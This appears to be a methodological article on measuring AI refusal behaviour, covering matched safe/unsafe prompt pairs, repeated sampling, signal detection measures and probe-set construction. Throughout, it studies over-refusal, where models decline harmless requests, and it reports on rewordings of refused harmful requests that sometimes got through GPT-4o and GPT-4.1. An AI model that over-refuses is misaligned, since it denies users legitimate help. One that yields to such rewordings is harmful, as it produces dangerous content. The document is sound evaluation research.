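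Suppose the model refuses 0, 0, 1, 7, 16 and 20 times. The refusal rate passes 50% between the exam and jury service, and adding rungs between those two would locate the boundary more precisely. If a new system prompt changes the counts to 0, 1, 6, 15, 19 and 20, the model has become stricter. The count rises most for the exam, from 7 to 15, and doesn't change for the party or the court hearing.

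To test ambiguity of intent, the evaluator would keep the question the same and change only the stated purpose. The evaluator would also need to watch length, because stating a purpose often adds a sentence, and responses to longer requests may be less stable. If refusals fall as the property being tested increases, something else is probably varying too. The rungs are not evenly spaced, so a one-rung shift in the boundary does not represent a fixed amount of change. A ladder can show only where a model's behaviour changes, and deciding where it should change is a matter of policy.

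A matched pair consists of two similar prompts, one that the policy allows and one that it prohibits. Röttger and colleagues edited their safe questions as little as possible to produce 200 unsafe ones, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Most safe questions have their own unsafe partner, but in the four types about discrimination and privacy, two safe questions share one. A model that refuses everything passes on the unsafe questions but fails on the safe ones. A model that reacts to the word "kill" treats both questions in that pair the same way.

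Both prompts in a pair can still be obvious cases if they are far from the point where a model's behaviour changes. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) reported in *OR-Bench* that XSTest had become too simple for newer models such as Llama 3 70B, which answered nearly all of its 250 safe questions properly. To build a larger and harder set, they had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite each as five harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether the rewrites were safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts and a separate set of 600 harmful ones, but the two sets are not strictly paired.

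Cui and colleagues also made a subset of about 1,000 hard prompts by keeping prompts voted safe that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. They estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts voted safe are harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be about 1,450 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Because models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, the hard subset probably contains a higher share of them than the full set, so some of the refusals counted as wrong may be right.

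Pairing has since become standard for measuring over-refusal, which is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Membrane* (2026), which describes a defence for AI agents, calls it "the established methodology". In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) apply it more narrowly. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics, and their test has 1,539 pairs of prompts, each pair on a single topic. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the other asks the model to argue that the force's conduct was malicious.

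When the training data contained no harmless prompts from similar pairs, the trained model refused 91.9% of the harmful test prompts but also 32.9% of the harmless ones. Adding about 5,000 of these harmless prompts lowered the refusal rates to 87.7% and 4.2%. López-Ávila and colleagues report the rates for harmful and harmless prompts separately, but together they imply that the model handled both prompts correctly in at most 67.1% of pairs before the addition and at least 83.5% after it.

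In the published examples of these pairs, the harmless prompt is a question and the harmful one is an instruction to advocate or write something, so a model could tell them apart by grammar rather than intent. XSTest avoids this by phrasing every prompt as a question. López-Ávila and colleagues say that whoever deploys the model chooses where to draw the line between persuasion and legitimate political information, so another evaluator could reasonably mark some of the "harmful" prompts as acceptable.

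### A "borderline" label that missed the boundary

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) shows how much an author's labels can differ from a model's behaviour. Gondil asked GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent the same request in a new conversation. Gondil sorted the 300 requests, which covered ten sensitive topics, into five levels of harm: clearly safe, edgy but benign, borderline, likely harmful and clearly harmful.

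The refusal rate was 0.3% for the 100 borderline requests and 57% for the 50 likely harmful ones. A test built from the borderline requests would have had the same problem as a set of textbook probes, this time because the model answered almost everything.

Gondil doesn't say which model these two rates describe, but it is probably Claude Sonnet 4. The rates appear in an explanation of why prediction errors were most common at the "likely harmful" level, and Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model whose error rates are given by level. The 0.3% figure also fits a single model, since it would be one refusal in that model's 300 responses to borderline requests. However, an average over all four models could give the same figures.

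The 57% doesn't show that the likely harmful requests were near-boundary probes either. The model might have refused each one about half the time, or it might have always refused 57% of them and always answered the rest. Gondil argues for something close to the second possibility, reporting that each model had at most one request with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and that models nearly always either complied with a request almost every time or refused it almost every time.

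The design made it almost impossible to find a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Each request had an original wording and two paraphrases, and each model generally answered each wording once. With three responses, the only possible refusal rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. Even if a model had refused every request with a probability of one half, about a quarter of the requests would have looked consistent, and the rest would have scored 33% or 67%. Gondil reports one exception, a question about explosives, but the 50% given for it is the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions, not a refusal rate.

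With three responses, the only sign that a request may be near the boundary is a mixed result. For a request with a true refusal rate p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

If a model refuses a request with probability p, the chance that three responses will be mixed is 75% when p is 50%, and still 27% when p is 10%. GPT-5.2 gave mixed results on 75 of the 300 requests. We would expect about that many from 100 requests that it refuses half the time, or from about 280 that it refuses 10% of the time. Three responses per request are too few to tell these cases apart, and some of the mixed results may come from the paraphrasing.

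Larsen's 20 responses per request provide a better test and partly support Gondil. Whether partial answers are counted as refusals or compliance, only about 5% of requests had a refusal rate between 25% and 75%, on average across the four models, so the share between 40% and 60% can't be higher than that. But Larsen's requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and were written to be harmful. A collection of deliberately ambiguous requests would probably contain more near the boundary. The band may contain few requests, but it isn't empty, and an evaluator may have to screen hundreds of candidates to find a few dozen good probes.

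### How many responses one prompt needs

Suppose ten models each answer two prompts once, and five of them refuse each prompt. If the prompts were repeated, five models would refuse the first every time and the other five never would, while every model would refuse the second half the time. The single-answer results look the same, but only the first prompt is good for telling the models apart. The second is a near-boundary probe for every model, so it is good for testing whether a new system prompt changes one model's behaviour.

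Published tables of results often can't separate prompts that divide models from prompts that a single model answers inconsistently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page shows one response from each of 26 models to each of 300 prompts, so it reveals which prompts divide the models but not whether any one model would repeat its answer. The difficulties that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted to 192 models have the same limitation, since they also rest on one response per model. A prompt of average difficulty in such a table may be a textbook probe for the model an evaluator wants to test.

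In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested 2,446 prompts on four open reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They added 500 of the prompts, which were milder, because some models, particularly GPT-OSS-20B, refused so much of the original set. For each prompt, they generated five chains of reasoning from each model, then five final responses from each chain, giving up to 25 responses per model. A grader scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full and specific compliance).

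If a model refuses a prompt half the time and otherwise complies fully, the standard deviation of its scores is 0.5. The average standard deviation over all prompts was 0.212 for a DeepSeek model based on Llama and 0.045 for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B could therefore have split evenly between refusal and full compliance on at most about 9% of the prompts. Among responses that shared a chain of reasoning, the averages fell to 0.108 and 0.003, so whether GPT-OSS-20B refused or complied was almost settled once its reasoning was complete.

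In one example, the user wanted help with a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy. Yamaguchi and colleagues took five of GPT-OSS-20B's chains of reasoning and generated ten responses from each. Two chains led to compliance every time and three to refusal every time. An evaluator who had sampled many responses from a single chain would have concluded that the model always complied or always refused.

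Twenty-five responses from five chains of reasoning can therefore contain little more information than five independent responses. This is the design effect again, with five responses per chain and a correlation near 1 within each chain. Generating a new chain for every response gives a better estimate of the refusal rate. The table shows what independent responses can establish.

| Responses per prompt | Chance that a prompt refused 50% of the time looks perfectly consistent | Same chance for a prompt refused 90% of the time | 95% margin of error near 50%, in points |
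|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 73% | ±37 |
| 5 | 6% | 59% | ±33 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% | ±26 |
| 25 | Below 0.01% | 7% | ±18 |
| 100 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% | ±10 |

Five responses are enough to notice most prompts that the model refuses about half the time, and 25 can distinguish them from prompts that it nearly always refuses. Confirming that a refusal rate lies between 40% and 60% takes about 100. An evaluator can save effort by sending every candidate prompt five times and collecting more responses only for those with mixed results. The final estimate should use only the later responses, because selecting prompts for their mixed results makes the first five look more balanced than the model's usual behaviour.

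Larsen's advice to use at least three responses per prompt serves a different purpose, finding the label a model gives most often. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the most common of 20 labels 92.5% of the time, three matched it 95.1% of the time, and ten matched it 97.8% of the time. The one-response average is high because 68% of the requests always got the same label. On the other 32%, a single response was wrong about 23% of the time.

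The measured rate also depends on *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Depending on the model, 12.6% to 23.6% of requests got more than one label at temperature 1, compared with 4.9% to 12.0% at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word. A model whose responses to a request are almost evenly split between labels can therefore look consistent at temperature 0. If people will use the model at a higher temperature, the evaluator should test it at that temperature.

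Some apparent changes of behaviour come from the grader. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but Larsen's grader labelled the responses inconsistently for nine of those requests. The measured rate of change also depends on how partial answers are classified. On average, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once across the 20 responses when partial answers had their own category, 17.8% when they counted as compliance and 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

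### Refusals under small rewordings

Sending the same prompt repeatedly shows how much a model's responses vary by chance. Users also phrase the same request in different ways, and a model may refuse one version and answer another. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took harmful requests that GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 had refused and tested 25 rewordings of each.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
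| Original requests | 65 | 66 |
| Rewordings refused | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Requests with at least one escape | 27.7% | 31.8% |

The models refused about 95% of the rewordings, but nearly a third of the requests had at least one rewording that got a partial or full answer. Heverin concludes from this that testing a single wording overestimates safety.

The gap between the two figures is partly due to the 25 attempts per request, which give even a rare failure many chances to occur. If every rewording had had the same 4.4% chance of escaping from GPT-4o, about 67% of the requests would have had at least one escape. The actual figure of 27.7% is much lower, so the escapes were concentrated in a minority of requests. GPT-4o's 71 escapes came from 18 requests, an average of about four in 25 attempts for each, and the other 47 requests had none. Most of Heverin's requests were therefore close to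 textbook probes for these rewordings, and a minority were nearer the boundary.

Heverin measures this variation with *Refusal Boundary Entropy*, the entropy of the shares of refusals, partial answers and full answers. It uses the same formula that Guo and colleagues used for certainty, and with three possible outcomes its maximum is about 1.58 bits. For all responses pooled, it was 0.293 for GPT-4o and 0.346 for GPT-4.1. The pooled figure would be the same whether escapes were concentrated in a few requests or spread evenly across all of them. Calculating entropy separately for each request can show the difference, and the median was zero for both models. Evaluators also need the refusal rate, because a request that a model refuses 90% of the time can have the same entropy as one that it answers 90% of the time.

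The content of a request seemed to matter more than its phrasing. The escape rate for ransom notes was 16.0% with GPT-4o and 24.0% with GPT-4.1, while neither model even partially answered any request for malware code. The style of rewording had only a small effect. However, 16.0% and 24.0% are exactly four and six escapes out of 25, so the ransom-note category may consist of a single original request.

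Some escapes may also have been reasonable responses. Certain rewordings asked for a more general or less practical answer, and a model that gave one may have correctly judged that the request was milder. Every original request had been refused once before the study began, so the results could only stay the same or get worse.

Chance alone could explain part of the instability. Larsen found that 18% to 28% of requests changed label over 20 responses with no rewording, although in smaller models and at several temperatures. Heverin tested each rewording only once and did not have the models answer the original wording 25 times for comparison. An escape could therefore be due to the new wording, or the model might sometimes have answered the original request anyway. Collecting several responses to each wording would separate these explanations, much as Yamaguchi and colleagues separated the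 effect of the reasoning from the variation that remained after it.

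## Telling stricter refusal from better judgement

Suppose a developer tests a new system prompt on near-boundary harmful requests, and the model's refusal rate rises from 69% to 84%. The requests were hard enough to reveal a change, but the developer can't tell from them whether the model has become better at recognising harm or simply refuses more of everything. Fitting a response curve to the harmful requests doesn't help, because either change would raise the model's ability θ. To distinguish the two, the developer also has to send harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

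### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the two explanations. The theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. Refusing a harmful request is a *hit*, and refusing a harmless one is a *false alarm*. If H is the hit rate and FA is the false-alarm rate, then

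d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from harmful requests and the average from harmless ones. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

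In this invented example, two models start with the same refusal rates and then receive the new system prompt.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, old prompt | 69% | 16% | 1.49 | 0.25 |
| Model A, new prompt | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Model B, new prompt | 84% | 31% | 1.49 | −0.25 |

Model A has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while model B has only become readier to refuse, even though the two look identical on harmful requests. The criterion c fell for model A too, because the midpoint moved when the harmful requests became easier to distinguish. A fall in c is therefore not enough to show that a model has become stricter, and evaluators should also look at d′ and the false-alarm rate.

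Accuracy can't separate the two explanations either. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on a benchmark of when to use a software tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. The researchers then trained several models to act more readily, without significantly changing their sensitivity. This raised accuracy for models that had been too reluctant to act and lowered it for those that had been too ready.

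Ceiling effects also distort d′. A rate of 100% has an infinite z, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of responses. With this correction, a model that makes no mistakes on 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests has a d′ of 3.6, while one that makes no mistakes on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests has a d′ of 6.0. If every prompt is clearly harmful or clearly harmless, d′ mostly measures how many prompts the evaluator used. An informative test needs harmful and harmless prompts that are difficult to tell apart.

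### Thirteen models and 72 system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured both quantities for 13 models. They wrote eight kinds of system prompt, including "Refuse" prompts that put safety first and "Answer" prompts that put direct help first. They wrote each kind at three levels of clarity, from a vague priority to explicit rules with a default for uncertain cases, with three wordings at each level. They gave ten open models 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every system prompt. To save money, they gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest.

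The table gives each factor's partial η², the share of variation the factor explains after accounting for the other factors. Discriminability is the paper's word for d′.

| Factor | Discriminability (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Kind of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Models differed greatly in both sensitivity (d′) and criterion (lower values mean readier refusal), while the system prompts mainly changed the criterion. All 13 models had a lower criterion under Refuse prompts than under Answer prompts (0.302 versus 0.553 on average). Clearer prompts lowered the average criterion from 0.506 to 0.363 but did not significantly change d′ (2.36 to 2.41).

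An evaluator who tested only harmful requests would have missed this distinction and could easily have concluded that clear instructions help a model recognise harm. For a model with the average d′ and c, going from a vague prompt to the clearest kind would raise refusals of harmful requests from 75% to 80%, but about four of those five points come from the lower criterion. Refusals of harmless requests would also rise, from 4.6% to 5.8%.

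The η² values exaggerate how much more the kind of system prompt affected c than d′. The largest gap in c was 0.25, between Answer and Refuse prompts, and d′ differed by a similar amount, 0.21, between Answer prompts and those that told the model to rely on evidence. Because c is half of a sum, random errors in the two rates affect it about half as much as they affect d′, so a shift of a given size explains more of the variation in c than in d′. The better evidence for the paper's conclusion is that the criterion shifted in the same direction between Answer and Refuse prompts in every model, while the direction of the differences in d′ varied.

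The analysis also counts only explicit refusals as hits. It counts a miss when a model declines the harmful part of a request and offers a safe alternative, or when the model asks what the user means. A system prompt that encourages either response could lower the hit rate without making the model more harmful.

The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, was given the responses but not the requests. When one person labelled 105 responses from the three frontier models, the automated labels matched 18 of the 21 that the person labelled as refusals but only 5 of the 27 that the person labelled as safe help. Of the 22 safe-help mismatches, 16 don't affect d′ or c because the grader chose another non-refusal label, but it labelled the other six as refusals. A grader also has its own sensitivity and criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesises that longer explanations make a model more likely to reject the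 work it is checking, without necessarily making it worse at spotting errors.

### What d′ and c depend on

Neither d′ nor the criterion is a fixed property of a model. Harder prompts bring the two groups closer together, which lowers d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth's average d′ ranges from 0.98 for a DeepSeek model to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these two models received different sets of requests, so the figures don't rank them fairly. The main result is more reliable because it held when the researchers used the same 28 requests for all 13 models. In that comparison, the kind of system prompt had a partial η² of 0.215 for the criterion and 0.060 for d′.

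The criterion, c, depends on the mix of prompts because it is measured from the midpoint between the harmful and harmless ones. If an evaluator adds blatantly harmful requests, the hit rate rises and c falls, so the same model looks stricter. As Dong and colleagues point out, criteria from benchmarks with different mixes can't be compared.

Both formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally among harmful and harmless requests. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory without this assumption. If the evidence from harmful requests were 1.5 times as spread out as the evidence from harmless ones, moving the threshold by half a standard deviation would change the calculated d′ by about 0.17 without any change in the model's judgement. That is nearly as large as the 0.21 gap between system prompts.

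An evaluator who has tested several system prompts can check the assumption of equal spreads by plotting z(H) against z(FA), with one point for each prompt. If the prompts move only the threshold, the points lie on a straight line, and a slope of 1 means the spreads are equal.

### Three factors, one of them doubtful

System prompts change one model's criterion, but models also differ in how strict they are. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted response curves to eight safety benchmarks and estimated a separate ability on each benchmark for 134 models. They looked for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations between those abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three *refusal strictness*, *truthfulness* and *contextual harm*.

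Stricter models tend to score higher on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which all contain harmful requests, and lower on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and at −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. If models differed only in sensitivity (how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones), those that refused more harmful requests would also answer more harmless ones, and the correlations with OR-Bench-Hard would be positive. The negative correlations suggest that many models score well on HarmBench partly because they refuse readily. However, these correlations are across different models, so they don't show how much making one model stricter would increase over-refusal.

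Averaging these benchmarks into one safety score is therefore risky, because a model can improve on one by getting worse at another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a combined score for HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was easier to estimate from a few prompts if they first reversed OR-Bench-Hard. With 25 prompts, the correlation with the full score rose from 0.79 to 0.96. But the reversed score gives a model credit for refusing harmless requests, so it measures strictness rather than safety. In signal detection theory, adding the z-values of the pass rates on harmful and harmless requests gives d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes the two, while subtracting the second from the first gives −2c, which measures its tendency to refuse. The sum is therefore closer to what an evaluator of judgement wants, although it is harder to estimate.

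Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01). It rests on TruthfulQA and, less obviously, on Do-Not-Answer, which tests refusal.

Contextual harm is the most doubtful of the three factors. It is based on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a benchmark of health questions. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that the researchers graded by searching responses for set phrases. This method can miss refusals that are worded unusually, and it can count a refusal when a model apologises and then helps anyway. Either error would make the two scores correlate even if the benchmarks had nothing else in common. AdvBench also fits the factor's name poorly, since it consists of direct harmful requests and seems to belong with HarmBench.

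Grading probably doesn't fully explain the third factor, because the factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness, as it would if it partly measured real refusals. A researcher could test the grading explanation by having a language model grade the existing AdvBench responses and then repeating the analysis. If AdvBench then loaded on the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the third factor would largely be a product of the grading method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't examine this possibility, but they say that the factor names still need validation and that they can't tell from their data whether there are two factors or three.

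### Safety scores that track reasoning

All eight of those benchmarks test safety, so the analysis could not show how far the scores depend on general ability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analysed the results of 100 open models on ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions in total. The software was given no benchmark labels, and it found two main dimensions that matched reasoning and safety.

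Some benchmarks did not fall where their labels would suggest. The table shows the size of each correlation, without its sign.

| Benchmark | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | 0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. In one question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who is who and use the evidence instead of assumptions about age. A model that loses track can answer wrongly without being biased. On WMDP, a model scores better by giving fewer correct answers about dangerous subjects, and models that reason better tend to score worse.

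The two studies don't necessarily conflict over the number of dimensions. Ai2 notes that the dimensions depend on which benchmarks go into the analysis, and its set had no counterpart to TruthfulQA. Its models also all date from March 2025 or earlier. Correlations can also be low because a benchmark is near its ceiling and has little variation left in its scores. ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, was only weakly related to either dimension (0.40 and 0.32), but its average score was 92%.

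### When harder probes measure something else

If a safety test can depend on reasoning, making its prompts harder may change what it measures. For example, the deep puzzles in the study by Yang and colleagues partly measured puzzle-solving skill instead of firmness.

Refusal tests can change in the same way. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HarmBench results for 81 AI models. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests with added context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers fitted statistical models with one or more traits to part of the data and tested their predictions on the rest. The best single-trait model had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322, while a model with a separate trait for each type of request had 0.258. Ability on copyright requests correlated at only 0.45 and 0.60 with ability on the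 other two types, which correlated at 0.79 with each other.

Stewart and colleagues argue that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. Ai2, using different models, also found HarmBench's copyright questions much less aligned with safety than the rest. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright questions, two traits still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 versus 0.293).

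An evaluator looking for near-boundary prompts is also likely to pick copyright requests, because models in Larsen's study answered them far less consistently than requests about self-harm. Keeping only prompts with mixed results could produce a test that partly measures memorisation and leaves out self-harm entirely.

A difficult prompt can also test whether a model understands a harmful request rather than whether it is willing to comply. If an evaluator disguises the request, a model that would have refused the plain version may comply because it doesn't see the harm. If the request is too complicated to follow, a model may produce something irrelevant, which the grader counts as safe. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) found this second problem in models that handle sound and images, and recommends checking that a model understands a request before judging the model's safety.

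*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone, measuring separately whether they acted at a risky moment and whether the action they chose was safe. Across eight models, general skill at phone tasks correlated at 0.906 with producing a relevant action at a risky moment, but at only 0.239 with choosing a safe action once the model acted. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 were about equally good at ordinary tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), but when they acted at a risky moment, Claude chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval for the weaker correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.81, so the contrast between individual models is more convincing than the correlation.

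### Checking what a hard probe measures

The simplest check is to have the model explain, in a new conversation, what each request means and whether answering it could cause harm. The evaluator can then report refusal rates separately for requests the model interpreted correctly and those it didn't. This check can overstate comprehension, since asking about harm may lead the model to identify something it would otherwise have missed.

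A second check is to pair every harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same length and disguise, and to calculate d′ and c at each level of difficulty. If d′ falls as the prompts become more heavily disguised, the model is losing the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a lower refusal rate on the hardest prompts doesn't show that it has become more willing to cause harm.

Dong and colleagues also hold the required knowledge constant. They describe a room as either very dry or dangerously wet, pair each room with a humidifier and with an industrial dehumidifier, and ask whether using the tool would be wise. All four questions require knowing what the tool does and what the room needs, but the right answer for each tool changes with the state of the room. A model that gives the same answer every time, whether yes or no, gets half of them right.

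The evaluator can also vary a model's ability and willingness separately. Giving the model more time to reason mainly changes its ability, while testing a copy with weakened safeguards mainly changes its willingness. If extra reasoning changes scores on the hard probes a lot and weaker safeguards barely change them, the probes are mostly measuring comprehension. This separation is imperfect because extra reasoning can also change what a model is willing to do.

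With results from many models, an evaluator can repeat the comparison between one trait and several, or look for prompts that work differently for different groups of models. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall HarmBench ability and found that their results still differed on 13 of 398 prompts. When they matched the models separately on each of the three types of request, the results differed on only one. Mixing several traits into one score could explain the original differences, but the narrower matching may also have hidden real differences between the developers' models.

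These statistical checks need more models than most evaluators have. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing. Stewart and colleagues had 81 models for 398 prompts, and many of the models came from the same few developers, so they were not independent.

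## Building and maintaining a probe set

Most developers who want to compare two system prompts, or a model before and after fine-tuning, don't have results from 81 models, but they can still build a set of probes whose scores will move if the model's behaviour changes. The order of the steps matters because an evaluator who uses the same responses both to choose the probes and to score them can find a difference that doesn't exist.

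1. State the smallest change worth detecting. Suppose a loss of half a unit of ability would be enough to delay a release. With a discrimination of 1, it would lower a 50% pass rate to about 38%, and detecting it would take about 250 probes per condition if each condition had its own probes.
2. Write candidates across a wide range of difficulty, for example with ladders and matched pairs. Write several times as many as the final set needs.
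3. Pilot the candidates on models and conditions that the main study won't use, such as the previous version of the model and a third system prompt.
4. Estimate the difficulty of each probe, and its discrimination if there are enough models.
5. Select probes to fill a planned number of places at each level of difficulty.
6. Freeze the set, along with the grader, the temperature, the number of responses and the analysis.
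7. Re-measure the baseline with fresh responses to the frozen set.
8. Run the new condition, if possible on the same days as the baseline.

The last two steps guard partly against changes in the model itself. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one hosted model's results changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA questions over two months, whereas they expected ordinary variation of about 2%. A developer who compared a new system prompt with the old baseline would have attributed that change to the prompt.

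Difficulty measured by piloting on other models may not carry over to the target model, since a near-boundary probe for last year's model may be a textbook probe for this year's. To check, the evaluator can run the target model on a random sample of the selected probes and look only at the pass rate for each level of difficulty. If the pass rate is 95% at a level where it should be 70%, the whole set is too easy and the evaluator should go back to step 2. Judging whole levels largely avoids the bias that comes from choosing individual probes by the target model's results.

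### A pilot that hit the ceiling

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared two families of small language models. Pythia models use attention, as most current language models do, while Mamba models use a state-space model instead. Each test item contained a short text with a planted false statement, such as that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The researchers told the model to answer only from the text and counted how often it repeated the falsehood.

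Sadi and colleagues first tried 24 facts about capitals, chemical symbols and currencies. Each fact appeared in three versions of a nine-line text, making 72 items. The largest Pythia and Mamba models, with 2.8 billion parameters, both repeated the falsehood on all 72, so the pilot could not show any difference between them. (If the score counted resistance to the falsehood, this would be a floor effect.) Of the 1.4-billion-parameter models, Pythia repeated the falsehood on 70 items and Mamba on 17. If the researchers had piloted only this smaller pair, they would have had no reason to change the items.

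The main study used 111 facts and added texts of 31 lines. It also added items in which the planted statement was true, to check that a model could find the relevant line at all. The scores of the 2.8-billion-parameter models now differed, with Pythia repeating 650 of 666 falsehoods and Mamba 566. The gap was 6.0 percentage points with nine-line texts and 19.2 with 31-line texts, so the added length accounted for much of the improvement in separating the models.

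The harder facts helped less predictably. The new set included less familiar capitals, such as that of Burkina Faso, but the Mamba models repeated the falsehood least often on famous books and chemical symbols. In the longer texts, the four larger Mamba models repeated it for 35% of items about authors and 67% of items about capitals. Sadi and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to keep its own answer when the association is strong, as between *Pride and Prejudice* and Austen. An evaluator who looked only for obscure facts would have missed some of the most informative facts.

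This pilot did not meet the standard in step 3, because it used the same models as the main study. However, the researchers changed the kinds of item they used and did not select individual items on which Pythia and Mamba had differed. The difference also appeared in two smaller pairs that were not in the pilot.

In a second experiment, on how one wrong fact leads to others, the same researchers needed questions that models would get wrong. Questions they wrote themselves produced at most one usable error. They switched to 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts, and got 128 usable errors from three models. They listed the switch as a departure from their plan, so readers can see that they chose the new questions to produce errors.

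### Probes that drift back

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 candidate probes, and the model's true pass rate is 95% on 900 of them and 50% on the other 100. The evaluator collects five responses to each candidate and keeps those with two or three passes. On average, this keeps about 62 of the near-boundary probes and about 20 easy ones that happened to fail more than usual.

The selected probes have a pass rate of 52% in the pilot and about 61% when the evaluator runs them again, because the easy probes return to 95%. This is regression to the mean. If the evaluator used the pilot as the baseline, a new system prompt with no effect would seem to raise the pass rate by about nine points.

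*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) measured the same effect in real data from a benchmark that tests AI agents with and without "skills", which are added instructions for a task. The study examined 1,202 groups of repeated trials. It used some trials to select the groups in which agents succeeded at least 80% of the time without a skill, and held out others. In the selection trials, adding the skill seemed to lower success by 16.1 percentage points. In the held-out trials, the drop was 0.5 points (95% confidence interval from a 4.0-point drop to a 3.1-point rise).

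The study also selected the groups where skills seemed to do harm. The average drop shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9, but the confidence interval for the smaller figure excluded zero, so the effect was real and selection had exaggerated it.

The evaluator can fix this by measuring both conditions with new responses. They should not discard probes whose new baseline is far from 50%, because that would cause the same problem again. A longer pilot also helps. In the example, collecting 25 responses to each candidate and keeping the candidates with 10 to 15 passes would retain about 77 of the 100 near-boundary probes and almost none of the easy ones.

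Choosing the best-scoring model or system prompt causes a related error, because the top score is usually partly due to luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that this inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks by about 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. A developer who tries ten system prompts and keeps the best should retest it before reporting its score.

### Probes chosen against one model

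Suppose two equally good models each fail 100 of 1,000 candidate prompts, and their failures are independent. If the evaluator keeps only the 100 prompts that the first model failed, the second model will pass about 90 of them, while the first will pass few or none. Sampling fresh responses won't remove this bias against the first model if it fails the same prompts consistently.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of filtering with 18 models on four language-understanding datasets. The algorithm trained simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the examples, removed the examples that the classifiers got right, and repeated these steps. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the researchers filtered it with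 one of the strongest models.

The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model, but the ranking of the models changed depending on which model did the filtering. Models built on the same base as the filter lost the most. The algorithm also kept a disproportionate number of examples whose labels human annotators had disagreed on, so comparisons between models depended on the examples with the least certain labels.

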